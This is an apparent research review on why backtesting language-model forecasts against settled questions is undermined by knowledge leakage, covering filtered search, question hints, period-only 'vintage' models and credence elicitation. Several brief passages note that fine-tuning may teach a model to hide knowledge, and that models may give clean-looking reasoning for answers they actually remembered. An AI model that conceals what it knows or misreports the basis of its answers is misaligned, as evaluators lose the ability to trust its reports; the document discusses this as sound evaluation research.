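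Some kinds of knowledge are easier to suppress than others. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often prompting a model with an earlier cutoff date changed its answer to one that fit that date. Across three models, the prompt worked for 82.5 percent of direct facts, such as who was president, and for 70.0 percent of words whose meaning had changed. It worked for only 19.2 percent of events that depended on a later development the question didn't mention. For example, a model answering as if it were 2018 should say the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 hasn't happened yet. Old disputes involve many such indirect connections. A model might avoid mentioning plate tectonics and still give the matching coastlines more weight than a geologist of 1930 would have.

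Reasoning models succeeded on roughly 50 to 70 percent of these indirect cases, compared with 12 to 20 percent for ordinary models. This seems to conflict with the larger gaps that Li and colleagues found because the two studies measured different things. Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the model switched to the out-of-date answer, and a model that knows about the pandemic can work out that it should say 2020. Working out which answer fits the period is a different skill from forecasting without knowledge of the outcome.

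Models also have trouble imitating the style of a period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program trained to date prose most often placed the results in the twenty-first century, even when the prompt contained twenty examples. *Fine-tuning*, or training a model further on a small set of examples, produced text that fooled the dating program but fooled people less often. When expert readers had to pick the genuine period passage out of four, they chose it 56 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's version 30 percent of the time. Up to a fifth of the outputs in the study contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", followed by the thing not yet known. These disclaimers are direct evidence of later knowledge, whereas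 a modern style is only weak evidence of leakage, because a model can sound modern without knowing how a dispute ended.

### Whether the later questions were harder

The gap that Li and colleagues measured would mean little if the later questions were simply harder, which they may have been. A model that obeyed the instruction would be forecasting the events of 2023 a few months ahead but those of 2025 more than two years ahead, and distant events are usually harder to forecast. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, which suggests that the two sets were about equally hard when they opened. But those people were forecasting from the date each question opened, so their scores don't show whether the greater distance made the later questions harder for the model.

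A comparison on the same questions is more convincing. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data run to about the end of 2024, scored 0.136 on questions that resolved in the last three months of that year. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204 on them. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21, so it was not the better forecaster in general. Each model's score also got sharply worse at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and about 0.17 for DeepSeek in January 2025. If the questions had become harder at some point, both models should have got worse at the same time.

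Another possible explanation is that models know more about the world near their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score. Some of DeepSeek's advantage may therefore come from knowing what the world was like in autumn 2024 rather than from knowing the results, which makes it harder to say how much of the gap is due to remembered outcomes. The instruction still failed, though, because a model that obeyed it would have ignored the background from 2024 as well.

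### Search results and pages edited later

Testers often let a model search the web, as a good forecaster would, but restrict the results to pages from before the test date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this restriction on about 390 resolved forecasting questions, with roughly 100 pages retrieved for each. With Google's date filter, searches for 71 percent of the questions returned at least one page containing major information from after the test date, and searches for 41 percent returned at least one page that revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81 and 55 percent. A language model judged the pages, and its leakage scores matched those of human annotators on 76 percent of a sample.

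Later information got in by several routes:

- **Edits.** A database of missile tests first published in 2017 passed a filter set to 2021, although its owners had kept adding launches until 2023.
- **Sidebars.** An article from 2016 was clean in itself but appeared beside a link to news of a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
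- **Omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

These pages made forecasts much more accurate. The same researchers had a model forecast 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no search, and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked strongly. In ordinary use, a search would return a mix of both kinds of page, and some questions would have no such leak, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

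About 46 percent of the pages Google returned for 2021 test dates contained later information, compared with 27 percent for 2025 dates, because older pages have had more time to change. A date filter on the web is nearly useless for a dispute from 1930, since every page about it is recent. Scanned books and journals are safer, though they can include later prefaces and notes.

Even if no document contains later information, the choice of documents can reveal the outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and got pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. The search engine ranks old pages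 by what people now find important. Similarly, a search of geology papers from before 1930 might put Wegener at the top, which would show the model whose ideas turned out to matter. Using copies of web pages saved at the time avoids later edits but doesn't fix the ranking. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a simple ranking method based on word counts, or an older ranking model, and accept that the search results may be much worse.

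### Hints in the question

A question can reveal its answer to a model that has never seen the outcome. Paleka and colleagues call this *logical leakage* and explain it with a time traveller. Someone from 2035 asks you to predict whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because if nobody had found any by 2035, the time traveller couldn't yet grade your prediction. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021. If a tester who already knows the answer asks it in 2025, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one forecasting benchmark had this flaw, as did at least 10 percent in another.

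The usual remedy is to include only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. A set of settled disputes can't fully meet this condition, because it includes only disputes that ended. A model asked about an old controversy can therefore guess that it was settled, and often that the dissenters won, because testers looking for interesting questions tend to pick famous reversals such as continental drift.

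The effect on scores can be large. Suppose that 20 of 100 unorthodox ideas current in 1930 were later accepted, and a tester includes all 20 but finds only 20 of the 80 that were rejected. A model that gives each idea a credence of 0.2, which was the right figure in 1930, gets a Brier score of $(0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34$. A model that gives each idea 0.5, based only on testers' preference for reversals, gets a better score of 0.25 without any knowledge of geology.

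Questions written after the event can also hint at their answers. News reports mostly describe things that happened, and Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions in one set generated from news articles. A question about an old dispute might use a term that only the winning side adopted, or describe the winning theory more precisely than its rivals. Adding reversed versions of each question helps balance the yes and no answers, but the wording can still reflect hindsight. It would be better to take questions from the period, for example from lists of unsolved problems or the minutes of a scientific meeting, and to keep every one that later got a clear answer. The person who chooses and words the questions should not know how they turned out, which is difficult to arrange for famous ones.

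### Why a right answer proves so little

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) argues that no prompt can solve the problem of knowledge in the weights. The tester wants to know what a model would have answered if its training had stopped at the test date, but the only model available has also trained on what happened next. If it gives the right answer, it may have reasoned well from the evidence of the time, or it may have remembered the outcome. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have reasoned from that evidence and made a mistake, or it may have repeated what it remembers people believed then. The answers alone can't show which explanation is correct.

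Later knowledge can affect a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. If a current model is told that it is 1930 and gives a credence of 0.2 that continents move, it may have weighed the fossils against the apparent rigidity of the Earth, or it may have learned from histories of geology that most experts were sceptical. In the second case, the test would be scoring the judgement of geologists in 1930, as later historians describe it, rather than the model's own.

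The researchers also told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5 percent. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before the pretended cutoff and 98.0 percent for quarters after it, though nobody forecasts growth with 98 percent accuracy. After its real cutoff, in October 2023, it was right 40 percent of the time, but that figure is imprecise because it rests on a handful of quarters.

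Lopez-Lira and colleagues extend the argument to two other remedies. Fine-tuning a model to forget may only teach it to hide what it knows, and an outside tester can't tell hiding from forgetting. Removing names and dates often fails because the rest of the text identifies the case. GPT-4o read a company's statement to investors with the names, numbers, places and dates removed, and identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen, along with the quarter and the year. A description of the evidence for continental drift would be even easier to recognise.

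The argument assumes that the tester has nothing to go on except the model's answers. Zhang and Stadie prove a related result for Brier scores. From scores alone, leakage might account for none of a model's apparent skill, or it might be hiding forecasts as bad as the scale allows, and adding more questions doesn't narrow the range. They also show how little leakage it takes to distort a score. Let $h$ be the credence the model would have reached honestly, $y$ the outcome, and $w$ how far the leaked knowledge pulls the answer towards the outcome, from 0 to 1. The stated credence is then

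$$p = (1-w)h + wy,$$

and since the remaining error is $(1-w)(h-y)$, the Brier score falls to $(1-w)^2$ of its honest value. With an honest credence of 0.2 that continents move and $w = 0.5$, the model says 0.6. Its score improves from 0.64 to 0.16, so half of the pull gives three-quarters of the benefit. A model can gain a great deal from a vague sense that drift came out well.

### Attempts at repair

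One approach is to look for leaks in the model's stated reasons. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, break the explanation of a forecast into single claims and find the earliest date at which each was public knowledge. They then measure how much each claim influenced the forecast, using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A claim's Shapley value is the average change in the forecast from adding that claim, taken over every order in which one could add the claims. The leakage rate is the share of total influence that comes from claims dated after the cutoff:

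$$\text{leakage rate} = \frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of claim $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if the claim leaked and 0 if not. If three claims have values of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and only the most influential one leaked, the rate is 0.30/0.50, or 60 percent.

The researchers built a system called TimeSPEC that checks claims in this way, searches for replacements for the leaked ones, and forecasts from the claims that pass. They tested it on 2,769 questions with three models. For one of them, Qwen3.5-35B, the leakage rate was 5.2 percent with a dated instruction alone, 13.1 percent with date-filtered search, and 1.8 percent with TimeSPEC. TimeSPEC was only 1.5 points less accurate than the unchecked search.

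A second approach is to train the model to use only evidence from before a cutoff date. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the answers that earn a reward. The model writes several answers to each question, listing its evidence with dates. If any of them cites something from after the cutoff, the reward depends only on having few such citations. If none does, the reward depends mainly on accuracy. Across three tasks and two models, the share of claims that leaked later information fell from 2–13 percent to 0.6–3.7 percent.

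Qwen3.5-35B's results on two of the tasks show what these figures can leave out. In the stock task, the model must rank five companies by their returns over the six months from December 2019, using only earlier information. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average. In the legal task, the model must predict who will win an appeal. Higher scores are better on both tasks.

| Method | Stocks: claims leaked | Stocks: score | Law: claims leaked | Law: score |
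|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated instruction only | 12.7% | 0.690 | 2.1% | 0.675 |
| Date-filtered search | 6.8% | 0.603 | 4.0% | 0.890 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.5% | 0.590 | 0.8% | 0.811 |
| TEMPO | 2.4% | 0.630 | 0.6% | 0.741 |
| Dated instruction, on events after the model's cutoff | 0.2% | 0.497 | 0.0% | 0.647 |

Zhang and Stadie take TEMPO's lead over the bottom row as proof of genuine prediction. This is hard to accept for the stocks, because the six months cover the start of the pandemic, which nobody could have foreseen in December 2019. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that a model that ranks these stocks well is probably using later knowledge. The model did no better than chance on events it couldn't have seen. Its score of 0.630 with almost no leaked claims resembles the pattern in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, where models gave clean reasoning for answers they probably remembered.

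Both methods check only the claims a model writes down. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TimeSPEC blocks leaked knowledge without removing it from the weights. TEMPO could even train a model to use leaked knowledge without citing it, because it rewards correct answers with clean citations on questions whose outcomes the model may already know. It also requires public weights and dated training examples for each task, so testers can't apply it to most leading commercial models.

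*Fake-date tests* compare a model's forecasts when the same data is given a real date and a false one. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models the interest rate, growth and inflation for a past date such as May 2005, told them to ignore everything after May 2002 except those figures, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They then repeated the prompt with the same figures and instruction but changed the current date to February 2030. A model that used only the figures and general economic principles should make the same forecasts in both cases. The researchers compared 100 forecasts using the original date with 100 using the 2030 date, for 80 past dates and three economic variables, and none of the three models passed. Failing doesn't prove leakage, because a model may be sensitive to dates for other reasons, and a model that passes may be using later knowledge in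 both versions. The test would also be hard to adapt to old disputes, because a model would still recognize the evidence for continental drift if it were dated 2030.

The most promising repair uses information from outside the test. Zhang and Stadie propose looking for a sudden jump in a model's errors at its training cutoff, where memory of outcomes stops but general knowledge should fade gradually. This method detected leaks they had planted in specially trained models. Among leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage, and no significant leakage at the cutoff in five models that the ordinary before-and-after comparison would have flagged. The method works for recent forecasting questions, but not for a dispute that ended in the 1960s, long before any current model's cutoff. Their other method compares the model with a second one that can't have seen the outcomes. For a dispute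 from 1930, the second model would have to be a vintage model, which would be much weaker than the one being tested. Zhang and Stadie warn that if the second model is too weak to show the same normal changes over time, leakage looks larger than it is.

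## Models trained only on text from before the answer was known

The test requires a model that hasn't already learned how the dispute ended. A vintage model meets this requirement if its developer kept all later text out of the training data, which is difficult. Restricting the training text also makes the model weaker.

### Building a vintage model

The best-known example is talkie-1930, which Levine and colleagues released in April 2026. It has 13 billion *parameters* (also called weights) and was trained on 260 billion *tokens* (words and pieces of words).

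Levine and colleagues first collected English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. They chose that cutoff because works from 1930 are now out of copyright in the United States. They used mainly English text because checking the data requires knowing the sources well, and English is their native language.

Publishers in 1930 worked on paper, so software has to transcribe scanned pages, and conventional programs make many mistakes on old print. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on machine transcriptions reached only 30 percent of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Transcription software based on modern AI models is more accurate, but it sometimes inserted modern facts into the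 old text, so Levine and colleagues are building their own transcription system.

The developer then has to filter out anachronisms. Library catalogues contain wrong dates, and a reprint of an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. The talkie team used a program that flags documents containing phrases typical of later text, but it missed some. When asked who was president in 1936, an earlier talkie with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, although Roosevelt first won the presidency in 1932, after the training text was supposed to end. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some text from after 1945 clearly got through. It may not have mentioned plate tectonics, but nobody has a list of what else it contained.

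In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token of the collected text, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. This produces a *base model*, which can only continue a text. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on web text. The twin did better on standard tests on average. Removing questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved its lead on knowledge tests, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic.

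The twin could be useful in a backtest because it is as small as talkie but has probably read how the old disputes ended. If a tester told both models to answer as of 1930, the twin's lead would roughly show how much that knowledge helps a model of this size. The estimate would be too high if the twin also benefited from cleaner training text. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a historical one only in its training cutoff.

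The last step is to teach the base model to answer questions. Ready-made training examples would bring in modern knowledge, so Levine and colleagues drew questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's answers to new prompts, and trained talkie to give more of the kinds of answer Claude rated highly. Talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in lists, like a web article. Levine and colleagues accept that a modern judge inevitably makes the model less true to its period, and they hope to use vintage models as judges in future.

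A judge may affect a model's calibration by rewarding answers that sound more or less confident, or that agree with what happened later, so a tester would do better to use the base model. In *Chronologic*, talkie's base model gave the right answer the highest probability on 44.0 percent of knowledge and inference questions, compared with only 25.1 percent for the version trained for conversation.

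In April, Levine and colleagues were training a larger successor, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. It had probably not appeared by September, when Yakura and colleagues still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind and *Chronologic* tested no larger one.

### TypewriterLM and a test for leaks

Luo and colleagues took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Its training text is 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 onwards, nearly 98 percent of it from books in Harvard's libraries. To teach it question answering, they built answers from passages in period sources. An answer could contain only words from its passage, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the", and a program discarded any answer that broke this rule. Claude Opus wrote the questions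 for the first 1,000 answers, and people then checked them. A version of TypewriterLM trained on those pairs wrote the questions for another 287,860 answers. The rule keeps modern words out of the answers, but a modern model still helped select the pairs.

To test whether models' knowledge ended at their cutoffs, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They removed events whose descriptions contained a year and events that a modern Gemini model couldn't identify and date, which left 1,744. They asked each model whether it knew of an event and when it happened. The strict grading standard required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the information.

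| Model, trained to answer questions | Recalled from before cutoff, strict | Same, relaxed | Recalled from after cutoff, strict | Same, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

TypewriterLM's low recall makes leaks harder to find. It answered fully about only one of 1,168 later events (0.1 percent), which looks negligible, but it also recalled only 6.2 percent of the events it should have known about. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, that one answer suggests that text about roughly sixteen later events got into its training data (1 divided by 0.062), though a single answer is a very shaky basis for an estimate.

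Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their sources. TypewriterLM correctly dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, and an earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both facts probably came from serials: a yearly report on mineral resources that began in 1882 and the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The catalogue sometimes gave the year a serial started, so later volumes passed the filter. Leaks from serials are a problem for testing on settled questions because scientists settle many of their disputes in journals, and some leading journals are older than 1913.

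Vintage models are also less capable than modern models of the same or smaller size. Luo and colleagues compared base models on ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on either.

| Base model | Parameters | Text up to | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
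| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Some of the difference comes from unfamiliar language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote about 2,000 HellaSwag questions in older English, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66 to 54 percent, TypewriterLM's rose from 36 to 40, and talkie's stayed at about 52. They didn't rewrite the science questions. TypewriterLM did barely better than guessing on the hard set of those, and a model that weak can't be expected to weigh the evidence in a real scientific dispute.

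### Other cutoff dates

Ranke-4B, from a team of economic historians, is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents similar models for Polish, the team trained it on 80 billion tokens. Finance researchers have built models for individual years, including DatedGPT and the "chronologically consistent" models of He, Lv, Manela and Wu, which cover each year from 1999 to 2024. Luo and colleagues say each model in these yearly families has at most 4 billion parameters and about 100 billion training tokens.

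A tester could use a series of models with different cutoffs to see how a credence changes as evidence comes in. For example, the tester could ask models with cutoffs in 2019, 2020 and 2021 whether a new respiratory virus like Covid would spread through the air. If the credence rose between the 2019 and 2020 models, it would have risen before the World Health Organization changed its position in December 2021.

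Few models have cutoffs between 1946 and 1999. Copyright is a large part of the reason, since text from before 1931 is much easier to obtain. The StoriesLM family has cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, but its models have only 110 million parameters and fill in blanks instead of writing text. For continental drift, the most interesting cutoff might be 1960, when the magnetic evidence from old rocks was available but the magnetic stripes on the sea floor were still unexplained. None of these families has a capable model for that date.

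### Surprisingness

Levine and colleagues wanted to know how well talkie anticipates the future. As an early attempt, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times and calculated how *surprising* each was to the model. They measured this in bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}.$$

$P(\text{text})$ is the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. It is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in turn. A byte is about one letter. Each extra bit halves the probability.

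In Luo and colleagues' version of the test, talkie's base model averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for events after it. For a 60-letter description, that is about 68 bits before the cutoff and 96 after, so the model assigns the later description a probability $2^{28}$, or roughly 270 million, times lower. In Levine and colleagues' chart, surprisingness rises after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. A modern model shows no such rise, so the measure roughly indicates a model's knowledge cutoff.

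The surprisingness of a sentence depends on its particular words, so it is not a credence in the proposition the sentence expresses. "The continents have drifted apart" and "the land masses were once joined" make much the same claim, and a model has to divide its probability among these and every other wording. A true sentence can be very improbable because it contains an unfamiliar name, and a false one can be fairly probable because people often wrote it. Credences in a claim and its denial have to add up to 1, but the probabilities of two contradictory sentences can both be tiny.

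*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) gives an example in which a language model's phrase probabilities almost exclusively favoured one answer, while a separate calculation from the same evidence gave most of the probability to another. A correction fitted on other examples recovered much of the missing probability. A tester might be able to fit a similar correction for a vintage model, using questions settled before its training cutoff.

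### Eliciting a credence

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely a statement is to be true. The prompts in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of modern models, do this and require a percentage on the last line. Talkie's conversational version could answer the same question, but the number might not mean much because Talkie, like all vintage models, is weak. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many responses from each model to infer its underlying belief about a case, then checked how well a single stated probability summarized that belief. For the best models, the stated probability retained over 90 percent of the predictive performance, but for weak models it was a much worse summary.

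It may work better to end the prompt where "yes" or "no" should come next and compare the probabilities of those two words:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

With such short answers, length and style matter much less. A model may still lean towards "yes" whatever the question, so the tester should ask about both the claim and its denial, and combine the results:

$$\text{credence} = \frac{c(\text{claim}) + 1 - c(\text{denial})}{2}.$$

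Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to "the continents have moved" and 0.6 to "the continents have always kept their present places". These should add up to 1 but add up to 1.3, so the model leans towards "yes" by 0.15 each time. The combined credence that the continents have moved is $(0.7 + (1 - 0.6))/2 = 0.55$.

The denial of a claim should be worded as a geologist of 1930 might have written it, since a small model may handle "it is not the case that" poorly. Trying several pairs of wordings is also worthwhile. If the credence ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the phrasing, the model doesn't really have a credence that a tester could score.

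Another method is to sample many answers and count them. Yakura and colleagues did this with the model talkie, treating its verdicts on a question as a distribution over positions. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household, and had the model complete each one repeatedly. They needed the most common verdict for an experiment in which people tried to predict the model's answers, so they had no reason to score the frequencies as degrees of confidence.

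A base model continues a text as writers of its period would, so counting its answers or comparing "yes" with "no" can measure the opinion of the time rather than the model's confidence. If a fifth of the geologists who wrote about continental drift in 1930 supported it, a model that imitated them well would say "yes" about a fifth of the time. The same problem can arise with simulated ignorance. Including the evidence in the prompt and asking for a verdict might help, but only if the model can follow the argument.

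The evidence so far about what talkie expects of the future comes mostly from conversations. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the model's answers cast doubt on a second world war and describe a 2026 of steamships and railways. A user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, got the answer that it is "certain that India will never be free from British rule". This looks badly overconfident, since India became independent in 1947, but it is a single answer, in words, to one question. A proper test would repeat the question many times and also ask whether India will be independent by 1950.

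No published test appears to score a vintage model's credences on disputes that ended after its cutoff. *Chronologic* comes closest. It calculated Brier scores from the probabilities that seven models gave to candidate answers, and talkie's base model had the best score, 0.157, compared with 0.163 for its modern twin. But the answers counted as correct came from texts of the period, so the score measures how well a model's probabilities fit what people wrote between 1831 and 1930, whether or not those people were right.

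### What people printed, kept and scanned

Even a vintage model with no leaks was trained on only part of what people knew at its cutoff. *Chronologic* notes that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites. Yakura and colleagues add that the surviving record is partial and unevenly preserved. Luo and colleagues say their collection centres on the United States and Britain, with nothing from the rest of the English-speaking world or in other languages. These gaps may partly explain Talkie's answer about India, because British officials and their supporters published a great deal in English, and many Indians who expected independence wrote in other languages or not at all.

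The same selection could affect scientific questions. Wegener wrote in German, and continental drift had more support in Europe and South Africa than in the United States. A model trained mainly on books from an American library might therefore give drift a lower credence than the evidence available worldwide in 1930 justified. That low credence would partly reflect the library's purchases, not just the model's judgement. Cleaning the data can make this worse. Luo and colleagues dropped books with poor transcription scores, which may have removed cheaply printed works more often than expensive ones.

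Collecting text more widely would help, but some languages have far less of it. The Polish collection used for *Wieszcz-XIX* has 3.1 billion words from before 1918, a small fraction of what talkie was trained on. More text also means more chances for later information to leak in.

### Clean but weak, or capable but informed

Models trained only on text from before a dispute was settled are too weak to consult about open questions such as dark matter. In *Chronologic*'s test of freely written answers, talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 percent on knowledge and inference questions, while GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 percent. Users want to know whether they can rely on the confidence of models like GPT-6 Astra, but those models have read how the old disputes ended.

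*Chronologic* suggests that the first convincing imitation of the past may come from capable models that reflect on their own anachronisms, rather than from models trained only on text from the past. That may be right for a chatbot that plays a Victorian, but such models don't help with a backtest, because a model can imitate a geologist in 1930 perfectly and still have learned that continents move.

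A small model's calibration gives little direct evidence about a frontier model's. If talkie were badly calibrated, the cause might be weak reasoning or unstable answers, and a stronger model might not have either problem. Talkie could also be well calibrated just by giving everything a credence close to the base rate. Small vintage models can still help check the test itself. If talkie, which struggles with school science, did well on the disputed physics of the 1920s, hints in the questions would be a more likely explanation than insight.

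Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting improves with model size and worsens for more distant events. They have already trained vintage models and modern twins at several sizes for other tests. If calibration changed smoothly with size, a tester could extrapolate the trend to models as large as today's best.

A trend line fitted to these models would have to be extended a long way to reach frontier models. Training talkie took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, and frontier models use thousands of times as many. The supply of old text is also limited. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A model trained only on text from that period can't become much more capable than that unless developers learn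 to get more out of the same text.

Improvement with model size can also stop. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested six modern models on prediction-market questions that resolved after their training cutoffs. Larger models had better Brier scores only up to a point, and the frontier models barely beat a forecaster that always gives the base rate. The evidence is limited to six models that couldn't search the web, but it shows how extrapolating a trend could go wrong. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing lowers the Brier score of small vintage models by 0.02, and the largest scores 0.20. Four more tenfold increases would lower the score to 0.12 if the trend continued, but only to 0.18 if it stopped after the first.

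Researchers can test this kind of extrapolation on modern models before relying on it. They could score small modern models on events after their cutoffs, fit a trend, and see whether it predicts how frontier models score on events after their own cutoffs. Researchers would have little reason to trust the method for vintage models if the prediction failed, but success would make a trend in vintage models' calibration on old disputes worth taking seriously. However, frontier models also go through much more training after pretraining, which could change how confident their answers are.

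## Scientific and mathematical questions, and what has been measured

Vintage models are too weak to represent the models people use today. A tester can instead ask a current model about scientific and mathematical questions that researchers have answered since its knowledge cutoff. This excludes older disputes such as continental drift.

Studies of this kind measure different things, and doing well on one measure is little evidence of doing well on the others. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, provides an example of each measure.

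| What a study may score | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether a claim is true | Is the Riemann hypothesis true? |
| Whether someone will establish it by a date | Will anyone prove it by the end of 2026? |
| Whether the model can find it | Given only the mathematics of 1858, would the model think of it? |
| Whether the model can solve it | Can the model prove or refute it? |

A test on old disputes is meant to measure confidence that a claim is true. Forecasts about dates also depend on how fast research moves:

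$$P(\text{established by } D) = P(\text{true}) \times P(\text{established by } D \mid \text{true}).$$

Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that a conjecture is true and thinks that, if it is true, there is a 20% chance of a proof by the end of the year. They should then give a probability of 18% to a proof by the end of the year. If a proof arrives in time, the forecaster's confidence in the conjecture gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01, while the forecast about the date gets a poor one of 0.67, although both came from the same view of the problem.

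### CUSP: forecasting published advances

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a set of questions called CUSP. They collected 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, mostly papers in Nature, Science and Cell and widely read AI papers. GPT-4o split each abstract into a problem, a method and a result, and wrote up to four kinds of question from them. Grok-3 discarded faulty questions, and people checked a sample. This left 17,429 questions.

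One event was a December 2025 study, which found that a certain type of drug that acts on the body's opioid receptors strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening these painkillers' effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 had to predict whether anyone would show this by December 2025, choose the most likely of four approaches, estimate the month and propose its own method. It answered no, chose the wrong approach and predicted November 2029.

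The yes-or-no and date questions measure whether a model can predict what researchers will establish and when. The multiple-choice and open-ended questions measure whether it can recognise or find the method that worked. None of them requires the model to give a probability that a disputed claim is true.

The table gives results for events after each model's knowledge cutoff. Guessing would score 25 percent on the choice of mechanism and 50 percent on the yes-or-no questions.

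| Model | Chose the right mechanism | Yes or no | Median error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 51.9% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS | 46.6% | 52.6% | 12 months late |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 43.4% | 45.3% | 4 months late |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models can often identify a plausible route to an advance but can't tell whether the advance will happen. They add that every model did worse than always answering no, which would be right 57 percent of the time. That comparison is unfair because the 57 percent is the share of all yes-or-no questions whose answer is no (3,656 of 6,411), while each model's score is the average of its accuracy on the "yes" questions and its accuracy on the "no" questions. Scored the same way, always answering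 no would get 50 percent, the average of 0 percent on the "yes" questions and 100 percent on the "no" questions.

A more serious problem is that the models did hardly any better on events from before their cutoffs. GPT-5.4 scored about 50 percent on those events, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS did slightly worse on them than on later ones. But on Li and colleagues' forecasting questions, models did much better before the cutoff. If a model does no better on questions whose answers were available during its training, either it learned little from the papers containing them or knowing the answers doesn't improve its score.

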